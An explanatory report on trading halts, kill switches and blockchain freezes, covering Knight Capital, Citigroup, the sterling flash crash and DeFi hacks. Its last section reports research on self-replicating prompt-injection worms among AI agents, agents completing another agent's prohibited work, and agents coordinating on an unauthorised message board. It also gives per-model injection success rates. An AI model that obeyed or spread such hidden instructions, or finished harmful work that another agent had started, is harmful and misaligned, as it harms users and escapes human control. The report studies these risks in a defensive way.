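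By this measure, the halts made trading wilder. But the comparison could not be perfect. Exchange officials chose when to halt a stock, often because they knew important news was coming, and such a stock would have traded heavily anyway. Lee and colleagues allowed for how much press coverage each stock received and still found a separate effect of the halt, but press coverage is only a rough guide to what the officials knew.

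Automatic pauses remove that problem, since a computer applies the same rule to every stock. In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq order book records to study the pauses introduced after the 2010 crash. They compared the change around a pause with the change in a comparison group that did not have one, a method called difference-in-differences. Pauses tended to interrupt the price trend and helped traders find a new price. But volatility and the gap between bids and offers rose afterwards, and a wider gap makes trading more expensive. A pause can therefore protect people from selling at a bad price without calming the market.

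Hautsch and Horvath also found that traders behave differently when they expect a pause, which makes a clean comparison even harder to find. The rule affects trading even in a stock that comes close to its band but doesn't pause, so researchers can't use that stock to see how it would have traded without the rule. Gerig and Murphy had a related problem with the 2015 data. A pause cuts a price move short, so they could not tell how far a fund would have fallen, and they instead studied which funds paused.

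There may never be enough cases to measure the effect of market-wide halts. One would naturally compare days when the S&P 500 fell just far enough to trigger a halt, 7%, with days when it fell slightly less. According to the MWCB Working Group, the index fell 7% during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. From the start of LULD in 2013 to the time of the review, it fell at least 6% on only five days, all within eight trading days in March 2020. Trading was halted on four of them, which leaves only 11 March for comparison.

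## Which fast failures did halts miss or push into other markets?

Halts missed some fast failures because they barely moved the prices that trigger halts, happened in markets with no common halt, or ended before a halt could begin. In 2016, a pause in one market may have made a crash in another worse.

| Event | Size and speed | Stops in place | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 4 million trades in 45 minutes, most of them unwanted | Single-stock pauses and the market-wide halt | Knight stopped sending orders |
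| False Associated Press tweet, 23 April 2013 | US stocks down about 1% within minutes | LULD in some large stocks and the market-wide halt | Denials of the report |
| US government bonds, 15 October 2014 | Ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points in six minutes, and most of the way back in five | Circuit breakers in futures only | Prices reversed without a clear cause |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Down nearly 10% in about 40 seconds | A pause in futures only | Buyers returned |
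| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | $1.4 billion of mistaken sales in 14 minutes | Each European exchange's own halts | Buyers returned, and the trader cancelled the order |
| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | Over $19 billion of forced closures in a day | No common halt | Forced selling ran out |

### Knight Capital's runaway router

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. Its SMARS router split each customer order into smaller orders for the exchanges. Knight updated the router in July 2012 to join a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

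The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the old function. The 2012 update repurposed the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

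When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which now had no working counter. A normal router filling an order for 500 shares in lots of 100 would stop after five trades, but this one kept trading. While handling 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and owing $3.15 billion of 74 others. It lost over $460 million.

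Price-based halts were poorly suited to Knight's failure. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its trades partly cancelled out in any index, and its average trade was only about 100 shares. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half the trading, but these moves may not have been fast enough to trigger the single-stock pilot. At the time, the pilot's threshold for most smaller stocks was 30%. The pilot also didn't cover the first 15 minutes of trading, a third of the time the router was malfunctioning.

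Knight had no control that compared the number of orders entering its router with the number leaving it. That comparison would have exposed the fault almost immediately, since 212 orders went in and millions came out.

Senior staff at Knight could see unwanted shares piling up from the opening, but their monitoring tool couldn't block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the shares had a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. At the average pace, Knight would have passed that limit in about a second. Before the opening, the firm's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

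Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have delayed some customers' orders, but Knight could have done it without first understanding the fault.

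### Limits on orders and kill switches

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. It requires automatic checks that block an order before it leaves the firm if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, has a mistaken price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

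The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch. But the SEC faulted Knight for lacking a procedure to halt the router when it malfunctioned, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* listed such a control among the lessons for other brokers.

The European Union's equivalent, a technical standard called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and is more explicit. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every venue it uses. It must also limit the price, value and number of its orders, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the firm's system must disable it until a designated person switches it back on, a requirement that closely fits Knight's case.

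A kill switch can't reverse trades that have already happened, so its value depends on how quickly someone uses it. Knight built up an average of about $2.5 million in unwanted positions every second. At that rate, if an alert had sounded after five seconds and someone had cut the connection ten seconds later, the firm would have been left with about $37 million in unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion.

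Many banks may be unprepared to shut down a failing AI model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. Wang and Saxena also examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found that none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the language model. As released, these research agents can't place real orders, but a company that built on them would have to add the kind of limit that Knight lacked.

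### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Rules of this kind already applied to Citigroup's London trading firm on 2 May 2022, when one of its traders set out to sell $58 million of European shares. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks in Britain, reconstructed the morning's events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the order's value. Because a data feed was down, the system had used a price of −1, and the field showed minus 58 million, which looked right to the trader.

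A window opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss most of them unread. Another 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override, but they applied to individual stocks. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years.

The hard blocks stopped more than half the order. About $196 billion still reached the trading algorithm, or $189 billion according to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator. The algorithm's own controls then suspended orders worth $163 billion. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which probably limited the damage most. It sold $1.4 billion in the first 14 minutes.

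The firm's monitoring teams did little to stop the order. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff searched the newswires to find out why the market was falling, unaware that their own firm was selling. A second team sent an email 20 minutes after the order was cancelled. The trader noticed the mistake when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts.

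Sweden's main index dropped 6.8% in the first five minutes, then began to recover while Citigroup's orders were still active, so buyers seem to have ended the fall before the orders were cancelled. Citigroup was selling on exchanges in 13 countries, but each European venue had its own halts, with no common trigger.

A control inside Citigroup suspended sales of a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never tightened it again. The PRA concluded that the 5% limit would have made the mistaken sale much smaller. The two British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

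### Markets without a common halt

The market for US government bonds, known as Treasuries, is among the largest and most liquid in the world. On 15 October 2014 it had a flash crash in reverse, in which prices shot up and then fell back. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond, which moves in the opposite direction to its price, fell from 2.02% to 1.86%. That corresponds to a price rise of roughly 1.4%. By 9:45 the yield had risen back to 1.99%.

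Staff from five US agencies investigated the 12-minute swing in yields in a report that the Treasury Department published in 2015, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*. Weak retail sales figures had pushed yields down an hour earlier, but no news arrived during the swing. The day's range of 0.37 percentage points was the fourth largest since 1998, and major policy news explained the three larger ones.

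The electronic platforms for trading Treasury bonds had no circuit breakers. Treasury futures had them for extremely rapid moves, but futures trading also continued without interruption. The price moved in many small steps instead of a few large jumps. Trading volume was six to ten times its usual level, but the orders waiting in the book had shrunk to about a fifth of normal. For a time, banks that deal in Treasuries offered few or no bonds on the electronic platforms. High-speed trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller amounts.

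The staff found no single cause, and it isn't clear that a halt would have helped. Most of the price move reversed in five minutes, and the platforms did not have to cancel any trades. Someone who had to buy a large amount at the peak would have overpaid, but a five-minute halt would have lasted as long as the recovery.

The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 did far more damage. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000 that day after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on platforms in many countries, and no shared rule could halt trading on all of them. A platform can suspend its own trading, but this does not stop a blockchain.

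Borrowing turned the bad news into a cascade of forced sales. A trader might put up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position in Bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out that $1,000, so the platform automatically sells the position just before that point. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger a forced sale of the next trader's position. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures within 24 hours. When some platforms could not find buyers quickly enough, they also closed the winning positions of traders who had bet on a fall. Firms that had been using those bets as insurance lost that protection.

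Prices also diverged between platforms. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own price to value USDe that customers had pledged as collateral, so it forcibly closed some customers' positions because of a fall that was mostly confined to its own platform. It later paid about $283 million to compensate users affected by this and two similar tokens. A reference price based on several exchanges could have prevented many of these closures without a halt.

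A halt on one platform would have interrupted the forced selling there, but prices elsewhere could have kept falling, leaving its customers with larger losses when trading resumed. The tariff news was also real, so there was no reason to expect prices to recover fully.

### Falls too small or too brief

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell about 1% within minutes, briefly losing about $136 billion in value. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. The new market-wide halt had taken effect two weeks earlier, but it was not triggered because its first threshold was a 7% fall.

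Lowering the threshold to 1% would be impractical. By the earlier formula for the chance of reaching a trigger, a market with daily volatility of 1% has about a 32% chance of falling 1% at some point in the day, so trading would stop about every third day. A trigger based on speed, such as a 1% fall within three minutes, would stop trading much less often, but it would also do so when the market was reacting to important news that was true.

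A halt is more useful against a hoax when the fall is deep and someone can check the story. In August 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cost it $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount. Nasdaq staff then decided to halt the stock, the company denied the story, and the price recovered most of its loss after trading resumed. A price trigger might have halted trading sooner, but traders would still have needed the denial to know what the stock was worth.

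Some price moves end before anyone could react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, found 18,520 sudden spikes and crashes in US stock prices from 2006 to early 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Each was a move of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and contained at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice that the king is in check.

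Almost none of these moves would trigger an LULD pause, because a 0.8% change is well inside its bands and the move ends long before the 15-second wait does. That is reasonable if the price recovers immediately, since a five-minute pause would do more harm than a one-second dip. Johnson and colleagues suggest that many such moves come from trading programs reacting to one another, but price records alone can't rule out a simpler cause, such as one large order using up the bids on a single exchange.

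### When one market pauses and another keeps trading

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling plunged against the dollar. The Independent reported that it fell as low as $1.15, from $1.26 the day before, then recovered to $1.24. Dealers trade sterling around the world, mostly outside exchanges, so no one could halt the whole market. But sterling futures trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which automatically pauses trading when prices move suddenly.

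According to Business Insider's summary of an investigation by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, sterling first slipped 0.85% in eight seconds, and at 12:07 a.m. the exchange paused futures trading for ten seconds. The BIS raised the possibility that the pause made matters worse in the much larger market for sterling itself.

The pause could have done so because some dealers use the futures price as a guide. If the future trades at $1.2400, a dealer might offer to buy pounds at $1.2399 and sell them at $1.2401. A pause is meant to bring buyers back to the futures market, but once trading stops, the last price is soon out of date. The dealer can lower the bid to allow for the uncertainty or stop bidding. Anyone who still has to sell pounds must then accept a worse price, and other dealers may respond by lowering their own bids.

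Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, tested how much of the crash the selling could explain. Using past data on how orders move the exchange rate, they estimated that the observed sales should have lowered sterling by between 1.03% and 2.87%. The 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds was within that range, but the total fall of nearly 10% was far outside it. By about 12:07:17, almost no buy orders remained on the platform they studied.

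The Bank of England paper on which their article is based, *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, says that this gap might support the idea that the futures pause amplified the crash. But the gap shows that buyers disappeared without showing why. The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) also points to the quiet hour, stop-loss orders, sales by firms protecting their options positions, and staff who were less familiar with their trading programs. Like other automatic pauses, this one also begins only when prices are already moving violently. Noss and colleagues write that it is hard to know how much weight each explanation deserves.

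There is stronger evidence that disruption can spread between connected currency markets. In *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018) studied contracts to exchange pounds for dollars at a later date, which dealers agree privately with clients. Trading between dealers normally made up 61% of transactions in these contracts but fell to 2% during the crash. Dealers could therefore pass on the risk from only 31% of their trades with clients, and their own trading volume fell to less than 1% of normal. Hedge funds and other financial firms bought instead, but sellers got worse prices.

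Schroeder and colleagues then found that conditions in this market and the ordinary currency market helped predict each other from one second to the next. This fits a theory in which dealers learn from prices in the other market, so dealers in both become more cautious when one price becomes unreliable. The study supports the proposed mechanism, but it does not show that the futures pause triggered it, because it did not examine the pause.

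The five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 came just before a recovery, even though stock traders also relied on futures prices. The outcome may have differed from sterling's because much of the selling was in the E-mini, so pausing it interrupted the crash at its source. Most sterling trading happened outside the futures market, so the futures pause took away a price that dealers were using while leaving most sellers free to sell.

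## What happened when blockchains were stopped to contain an attack?

A trading halt gives honest traders time to return to the market, but a thief can use the same minutes to move stolen money out of reach. Thefts on blockchains show how well a halt works against thieves.

A blockchain is a record of who owns which digital assets, with identical copies held on many computers. Validators check new transactions and add them to the record. Their voting power is often proportional to their stake, which is the amount of coins pledged to them. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules, for example to run an exchange. Validators can stop a whole chain by adding no more transactions, or freeze one account by ignoring only its transactions. Whoever controls a smart contract can pause it if its code includes a pause function.

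### BNB Chain, October 2022

A bridge is a service that moves assets from one blockchain to another. On 6 October 2022 an attacker forged the proof that BNB Chain's bridge required and obtained 2 million new BNB, the chain's own currency. *BSC Token Hub Hit By $586 Million Bridge Hack* (2022) gives the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:26 | The attacker creates 1 million BNB. |
| 20:43 | The attacker creates another 1 million. |
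| 23:51 | The head of Binance, the exchange linked to the chain, announces the suspension. |
| 06:40 the next day | The chain restarts. |

BNB Chain had already paused when the announcement came, according to Fortune (2022), so stopping it took at most 325 minutes. Fortune valued the coins at $586 million, while Nansen's *BNB Chain's Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained* valued them at $566 million. The two accounts put the amount that reached other blockchains at $127 million and $137 million, so about three quarters stayed on BNB Chain.

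The halt doesn't fully explain that, because the thief had already had more than five hours to move the money. Nobody knows how much more would have left overnight without the halt. Stopping the chain within two hours of the first million being stolen would have prevented half the theft, because the second million was taken 137 minutes after the first.

Binance asked for the stop, but only the validators could carry it out. BNB Chain (2022) said that it had to contact them one by one across different time zones, which delayed the stop even though only 26 were active. Before restarting, the validators installed an update that fixed the flaw and froze the attacker's address. The attacker had created new coins instead of emptying customers' accounts, so the main loss for honest users was almost seven hours of access. The price of BNB fell by about 3%.

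### Sui, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. A faulty check in a software library had let the attacker pass off a tiny deposit as a huge one. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* summarises the exchange's own timeline, and the vote came the following week:

| Time since the attack began | Event |
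|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes | Cetus disables its main trading pools, but the $223 million has already gone. |
| Within 80 minutes | Validators start voting to reject the attacker's transactions. |
| When validators with over 33% of the stake have joined | The attacker can no longer move $162 million. |
| Five to seven days | Validators vote on returning the money. |

Cetus paused its pools too late to save the money in them. The later freeze on the attacker's accounts trapped 73% of the stolen money, because the thief had moved only about $60 million to Ethereum, another blockchain. The Sui blockchain kept running throughout.

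Chainflow, a company that runs one of Sui's validators, describes how the freeze worked. Each validator has a file of accounts to ignore and decides for itself which ones to list. If validators with more than a third of the stake ignore an account, its transactions can't go through. On Sui, 19 organisations together held that much.

The freeze stopped the money from moving, but returning it required validators to change the chain's software to let another address make exactly two transactions as if it were the attacker. According to the Sui Foundation, which supports the network and left its own stake out of the count, validators with 90.9% of the stake voted for the change. The plan was to put the money in a wallet that required four of six keys, with two keys each held by Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec.

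Cetus repaired the faulty contract and reopened in June. Until then, customers could not use its main pools. Cetus planned to cover the missing $60 million from its reserves and a loan from the foundation. Other holders of Sui-based tokens also lost money when several prices fell sharply on the day of the attack.

### Berachain, November 2025

Balancer is a set of smart contracts for trading tokens on several blockchains. On 3 November 2025 attackers used a rounding error in it to take more than $100 million across nine networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). One of the networks was Berachain, whose main exchange ran on a copy of Balancer's code and lost about $12.9 million. Rekt's *Balancer* reconstructs the morning, again in UTC:

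| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:46 | A monitoring firm detects the first abnormal trades. |
| About 08:07 | Balancer has paused all the pools it still can. |
| 08:39 | The first copycat attack begins. |
| About 09:45 | Berachain's validators halt the entire chain. |

The halt came about 120 minutes after the first theft on any network. Validators and Berachain's developers coordinated it, according to The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025). The developers then wrote an update that blocked further attacks and kept the stolen tokens from leaving the chain. Almost 22 hours after the halt, The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025) reported that the chain was still down, waiting for the companies that connect users to it to install the update.

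Berachain recovered all the money, but it was lucky that the tokens had ended up with a trading bot operator who offered to return them. He described himself as a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. The halt kept the tokens within reach while the two sides negotiated, but it wasn't tested against a determined thief. Honest users lost about a day of access. Berachain's own token fell 10%, then recovered when the project announced the return of the funds, according to crypto.news.

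Balancer's own pools provide a better test. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, explain that the power to pause its older pools expired after a fixed period, so nobody could stop the theft there. The newer pools shared the flaw that the attacker exploited, but Balancer could still pause them, and doing so contained the loss. This is about as close as a real attack comes to an experiment, though the two groups of pools may have differed in other ways.

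The pause also protected the newer pools from copycats. The original attacker had published a program on the blockchain that anyone could adapt, and 27 other projects had copied Balancer's code. Attacks on those projects were still happening a week later.

Sonic, another of the networks, tried a narrower stop and froze the attacker's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked transfers sent from those accounts, but the attacker had signed permissions that let a different account collect the tokens. According to Elem and Talmon, 78.5% of the money escaped.

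### How often does a pause come in time?

Rescues are less common than the famous cases suggest. In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) studied 181 incidents from 2018 to 2022 in decentralised finance (DeFi), the financial services that run on smart contracts. Of 183 victims, 87 had a pause function. Only 51 of these used it within 48 hours, including 25 within six hours and one within the first hour.

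Zhou and colleagues also found no strong evidence that precautions reduced the harm from an attack. They measured precautions by whether the victim had had its code audited and whether it had a pause function. Harm was lower where the response was better, as measured by how soon the pause came and whether the victim disclosed the attack. The sample was small, but the result fits the timing figures, since a pause function is of little use to a team that takes six hours to activate it.

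In 56% of the attacks, the attacker put a malicious program on the blockchain some time before using it, so defenders could in theory have read the program and paused the target before losing anything. Some thefts, however, happen too quickly for anyone to interrupt. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) counts over $136 million lost in 2023 to exploits that took only a few transactions or blocks. It therefore looks at ways to limit how often anyone can use a contract within a short period, which would slow an attack without anyone having to decide to pause.

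Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency stop could in principle have helped in 601 of them. Someone intervened in 130. For 52 well-documented interventions, they compared who had the authority to act:

| Who could order the stop | Cases | Typical time to stop | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of key holders | 38 | 30 minutes | 38% |
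| An appointed council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The high success of votes is misleading. There were only five, and Elem and Talmon caution that their success reflects recovering money more than stopping a theft quickly. In two of them, including Sui, a freeze had trapped the money before the vote. The times also start at the first credible alert, so they leave out any period when nobody had noticed the theft. At Ronin, a bridge that lost $625 million in 2022, that period lasted six days.

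Stopping a whole application or chain did not work noticeably better than stopping one account or feature. The narrower stops had a median success of 26%, against 10% for the broader ones, and took a median of 90 minutes instead of 114. The average success rates were much closer, at 43.5% for narrower stops and 40.4% for broader ones. People may save the broadest stops for the worst attacks, which would make those stops look less effective than they are.

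A slow freeze can still catch some stolen funds if the thief is slow to move them. On 18 April 2026, attackers took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a DeFi service. Two days later, the security council of Arbitrum, a blockchain, froze about $71 million of it, according to *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (Miller, 2026).

### A circuit breaker inside the token

Most of these stops needed people to agree on them during the attack. In *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*, a talk for the Financial Cryptography 2026 workshops, Vander Vos proposed an automatic alternative for sudden price crashes. Nobody can halt trading on every decentralised exchange, so he put the circuit breaker in the token's own smart contract. When it triggers, the contract rejects all transfers of the token for five minutes, whichever exchange people use. It can also send a halt signal to versions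 of the token on other blockchains.

The trigger can be anything that a smart contract can check, such as a large fall from a reference price. Vander Vos describes three ways to monitor it:

| When the price is checked | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before every transfer | Responds immediately | Makes every transfer slower and more expensive |
| Continuously, by an outside service | Costs less and allows more complex rules | An attacker could manipulate the service |
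| At intervals | Spreads the cost | Can miss a crash between checks |

The talk presents a design but no tests or results. Its price trigger would suit a crash like the one in October 2025 better than a theft, which may barely move the price. BNB's fall of about 3% would probably not have triggered it. Exchanges that record customers' balances in their own books could also keep trading the token during the pause. Five minutes is very short compared with the seven hours BNB Chain needed for its repair, or the day Berachain needed.

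### Who should be able to stop a blockchain?

Many people use blockchains because no company or government is supposed to be able to block their transactions. Critics argue that a successful halt proves that someone can block them. Blockworks' *Binance's Crypto Dips on Heels of Confirmed Exploit on BNB Chain* made this point about BNB Chain's 26 active validators. Critics quoted in Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test* called the Sui freeze a slippery slope and warned that regulators could demand the same for other accounts.

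They also doubted that Sui's validators were free to refuse. A validator needed a stake of 30 million SUI, worth about $114 million, and many relied on the foundation for a significant part of it. Chainflow supported the freeze as an emergency measure but shared the concern about conflicts of interest. It also thought the vote was rushed, since a validator might have only 48 hours to consult the people whose coins it represented.

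BNB Chain replied that "decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped" and that it had needed to persuade validators individually. That need gives some protection against abuse, but it also helps explain why the stop took five hours. Berachain's co-founder largely conceded the point, saying that the chain was less decentralised than Ethereum and that protecting users' money was the responsible choice. Chainflow argued that validators on any blockchain can ignore an account, so the key issue is how many must agree to freeze it.

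The critics are right that these powers are used for more than stopping hacks. Elem and Talmon note that in January 2026 Tether, which issues a token worth one dollar, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. Someone could also trigger an emergency stop maliciously, which Elem and Talmon cite as one reason such mechanisms are hard to maintain. The lending service MakerDAO, now called Sky, has retired its emergency shutdown.

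They propose weighing these costs with a formula:

expected cost = cost of distrust + chance of attack × (time to stop × loss per minute + disruption)

Suppose a service has a 10% chance of an attack that would take $1 million a minute, and stopping the service would cause $2 million of disruption. The second part of the formula is then $3.2 million if key holders can act in 30 minutes, and $7.7 million if a council needs 75 minutes. The key holders are the better choice only if distrust of them would cost less than $4.5 million more than distrust of the council.

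This assumes the theft continues at a steady rate. Cetus's pools lost the full $223 million within half an hour, so a pause after 30 minutes would have been no better than one after 75 minutes. Elem and Talmon also acknowledge that nobody can measure the cost of distrust with much confidence.

Some projects keep the power but limit it. StakeWise, a service affected by the Balancer attack, let a group of seven key holders cancel stolen tokens and reissue them, which recovered $20.7 million. Its team then started a vote to give up that power. Balancer's older pools show the risk of giving it up too early. Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause function expire only after the code has passed set security checks, not on a fixed date.

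## How fast could a failure spread among AI agents, and how much time would a pause buy?

A hostile instruction is harder to contain than stolen money. Freezing a thief's account traps whatever money is still in it, but one compromised AI agent can pass an instruction to many others, and each of them can do the same. The value of a pause therefore depends on how many copies of the instruction exist when the pause begins and how many are left when it ends.

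This kind of failure is replicating spread, in which each compromised agent passes on the message that compromised it, as a computer worm does. Harm can also spread without compromise, when agents that are working properly react to bad information and amplify its effects. Suppose a false record shows that a warehouse is nearly out of a part. Purchasing agents order extra to be safe, which causes a real shortage, and other companies' agents see this and order extra too. Wang and Saxena give the example of an invented court case that lawyers cite in good faith after finding it in someone else's filing.

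A price crash can spread without any trader's system being compromised. Unlike other failures that spread this way, the crash may end because the falling price is enough to bring back buyers.

| | Price crash | Replicating spread | Other spread without compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries it | Falling prices | A hostile message that agents copy to each other | False news or records that sound agents act on |
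| Does a patch exist? | No, traders are reacting to real prices | Only partial ones | Not for the agents, but someone can correct the information |
| What ends it | Buyers return | Defenders remove every copy, or each copy reaches too few vulnerable agents | Agents get correct information or stop reacting |

Patches only partly prevent replicating spread, because agents must follow instructions to be useful. Wang and Saxena cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Isolating compromised agents can still slow this kind of spread, but it doesn't help with the warehouse shortage, where no agent is compromised. A full pause interrupts both kinds of spread without anyone first having to work out which is happening.

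### How readily do agents pass on a compromise?

Researchers first showed an attack replicating across a large population of AI agents in a 2024 simulation known as Agent Smith, which Wang and Saxena summarise. They placed one altered image in the memory of one agent, in a population of up to a million that chatted in pairs. The image spread exponentially and compromised almost all of them. If each compromised agent meets one other agent per round, the number compromised can at most double each round, so going from one agent to a million takes at least 20 rounds.

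The *AgentWorm* experiments used real software, running unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the hostile instruction stayed in the agent's settings, took effect after a restart and spread to other agents. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on which of five AI models ran the agent. The attacking agent could make up to three attempts. On the first attempt alone, the rates ranged from 22% to 62%.

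Compromised agents did not recover by themselves, and in all of a further 90 trials the instruction was still in place after five restarts. An agent could also behave harmlessly while still compromised. When the researchers blocked the harmful commands, the damage stopped, but agents still passed on the instruction in 70% of trials.

A hostile message would probably spread more slowly between real agents. The test network carried little other traffic. In a busy channel, the message would compete with others, and a person might notice it. Agents that had to retype the instruction also garbled it a little each time, and those chains lasted three steps on average. Chains in which agents shared a link or an add-on lasted more than four, and the test stopped at five steps.

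A failure may not need an attacker. After OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board in 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues tested whether an agent that rarely misbehaves by itself will continue another agent's misbehaviour (*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Their test, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and software releases. In each, an agent receives a legitimate task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or a half-finished piece of unsafe work with the instruction to continue.

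| Model | Harmful acts in normal tasks | After a direct harmful request | After exposure to unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that refuses a harmful request may still carry it out if another agent seems to have started the job already. How much of the work is already done matters. DeepSeek's model did no harm when it received only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the unsafe work, but it completed a fully prepared harmful action 85% of the time.

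The results can't show that a failure would spread, because a modified model wrote the unsafe work and nobody measured whether the receiving agents would pass it on. Each model also attempted each scenario only once per condition, so even a model with no harmful acts in 20 normal tasks could have a true rate of almost 14%. The gap between normal tasks and exposure to the unsafe work is too large for this uncertainty to explain, so testing agents separately can make a connected group look safer than it is.

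### From success rates to outbreaks

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that one case causes. For agents, Wang and Saxena calculate it as

R = fan-out × success per reader

Fan-out is the number of agents that read each message or post. Success per reader is the chance that a reader obeys the hostile message and passes it on. The spread can grow if R is above 1, but it dies out if R is below 1 because each compromised agent then compromises fewer than one other on average.

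Wang and Saxena take their success rates from published tests of whether agents obey instructions hidden in what they read. In one of these tests, the most resistant leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, obeyed 10.7% of the time. If 20 agents read each message, R is 20 × 0.107, or 2.14, so each compromised agent compromises about two others on average. Starting from one compromised agent, the tenth generation would have about 2,000 new cases.

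Even with R above 1, the spread may fizzle out early by chance. Let *q* be the probability that this happens, starting from one compromised agent. Each of its 20 readers must either resist, with probability 0.893, or give in and start a chain that later dies out, with probability 0.107 × *q*. So

*q* = (0.893 + 0.107*q*)²⁰

The solution is about 0.15, so a single compromised agent starts an outbreak about 85% of the time. All 20 of the first readers resist about 10% of the time, which accounts for most of the cases without an outbreak.

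| Success per reader | 5 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| 27.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 57% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 63.3% (GPT-5.4, against adaptive attacks) | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

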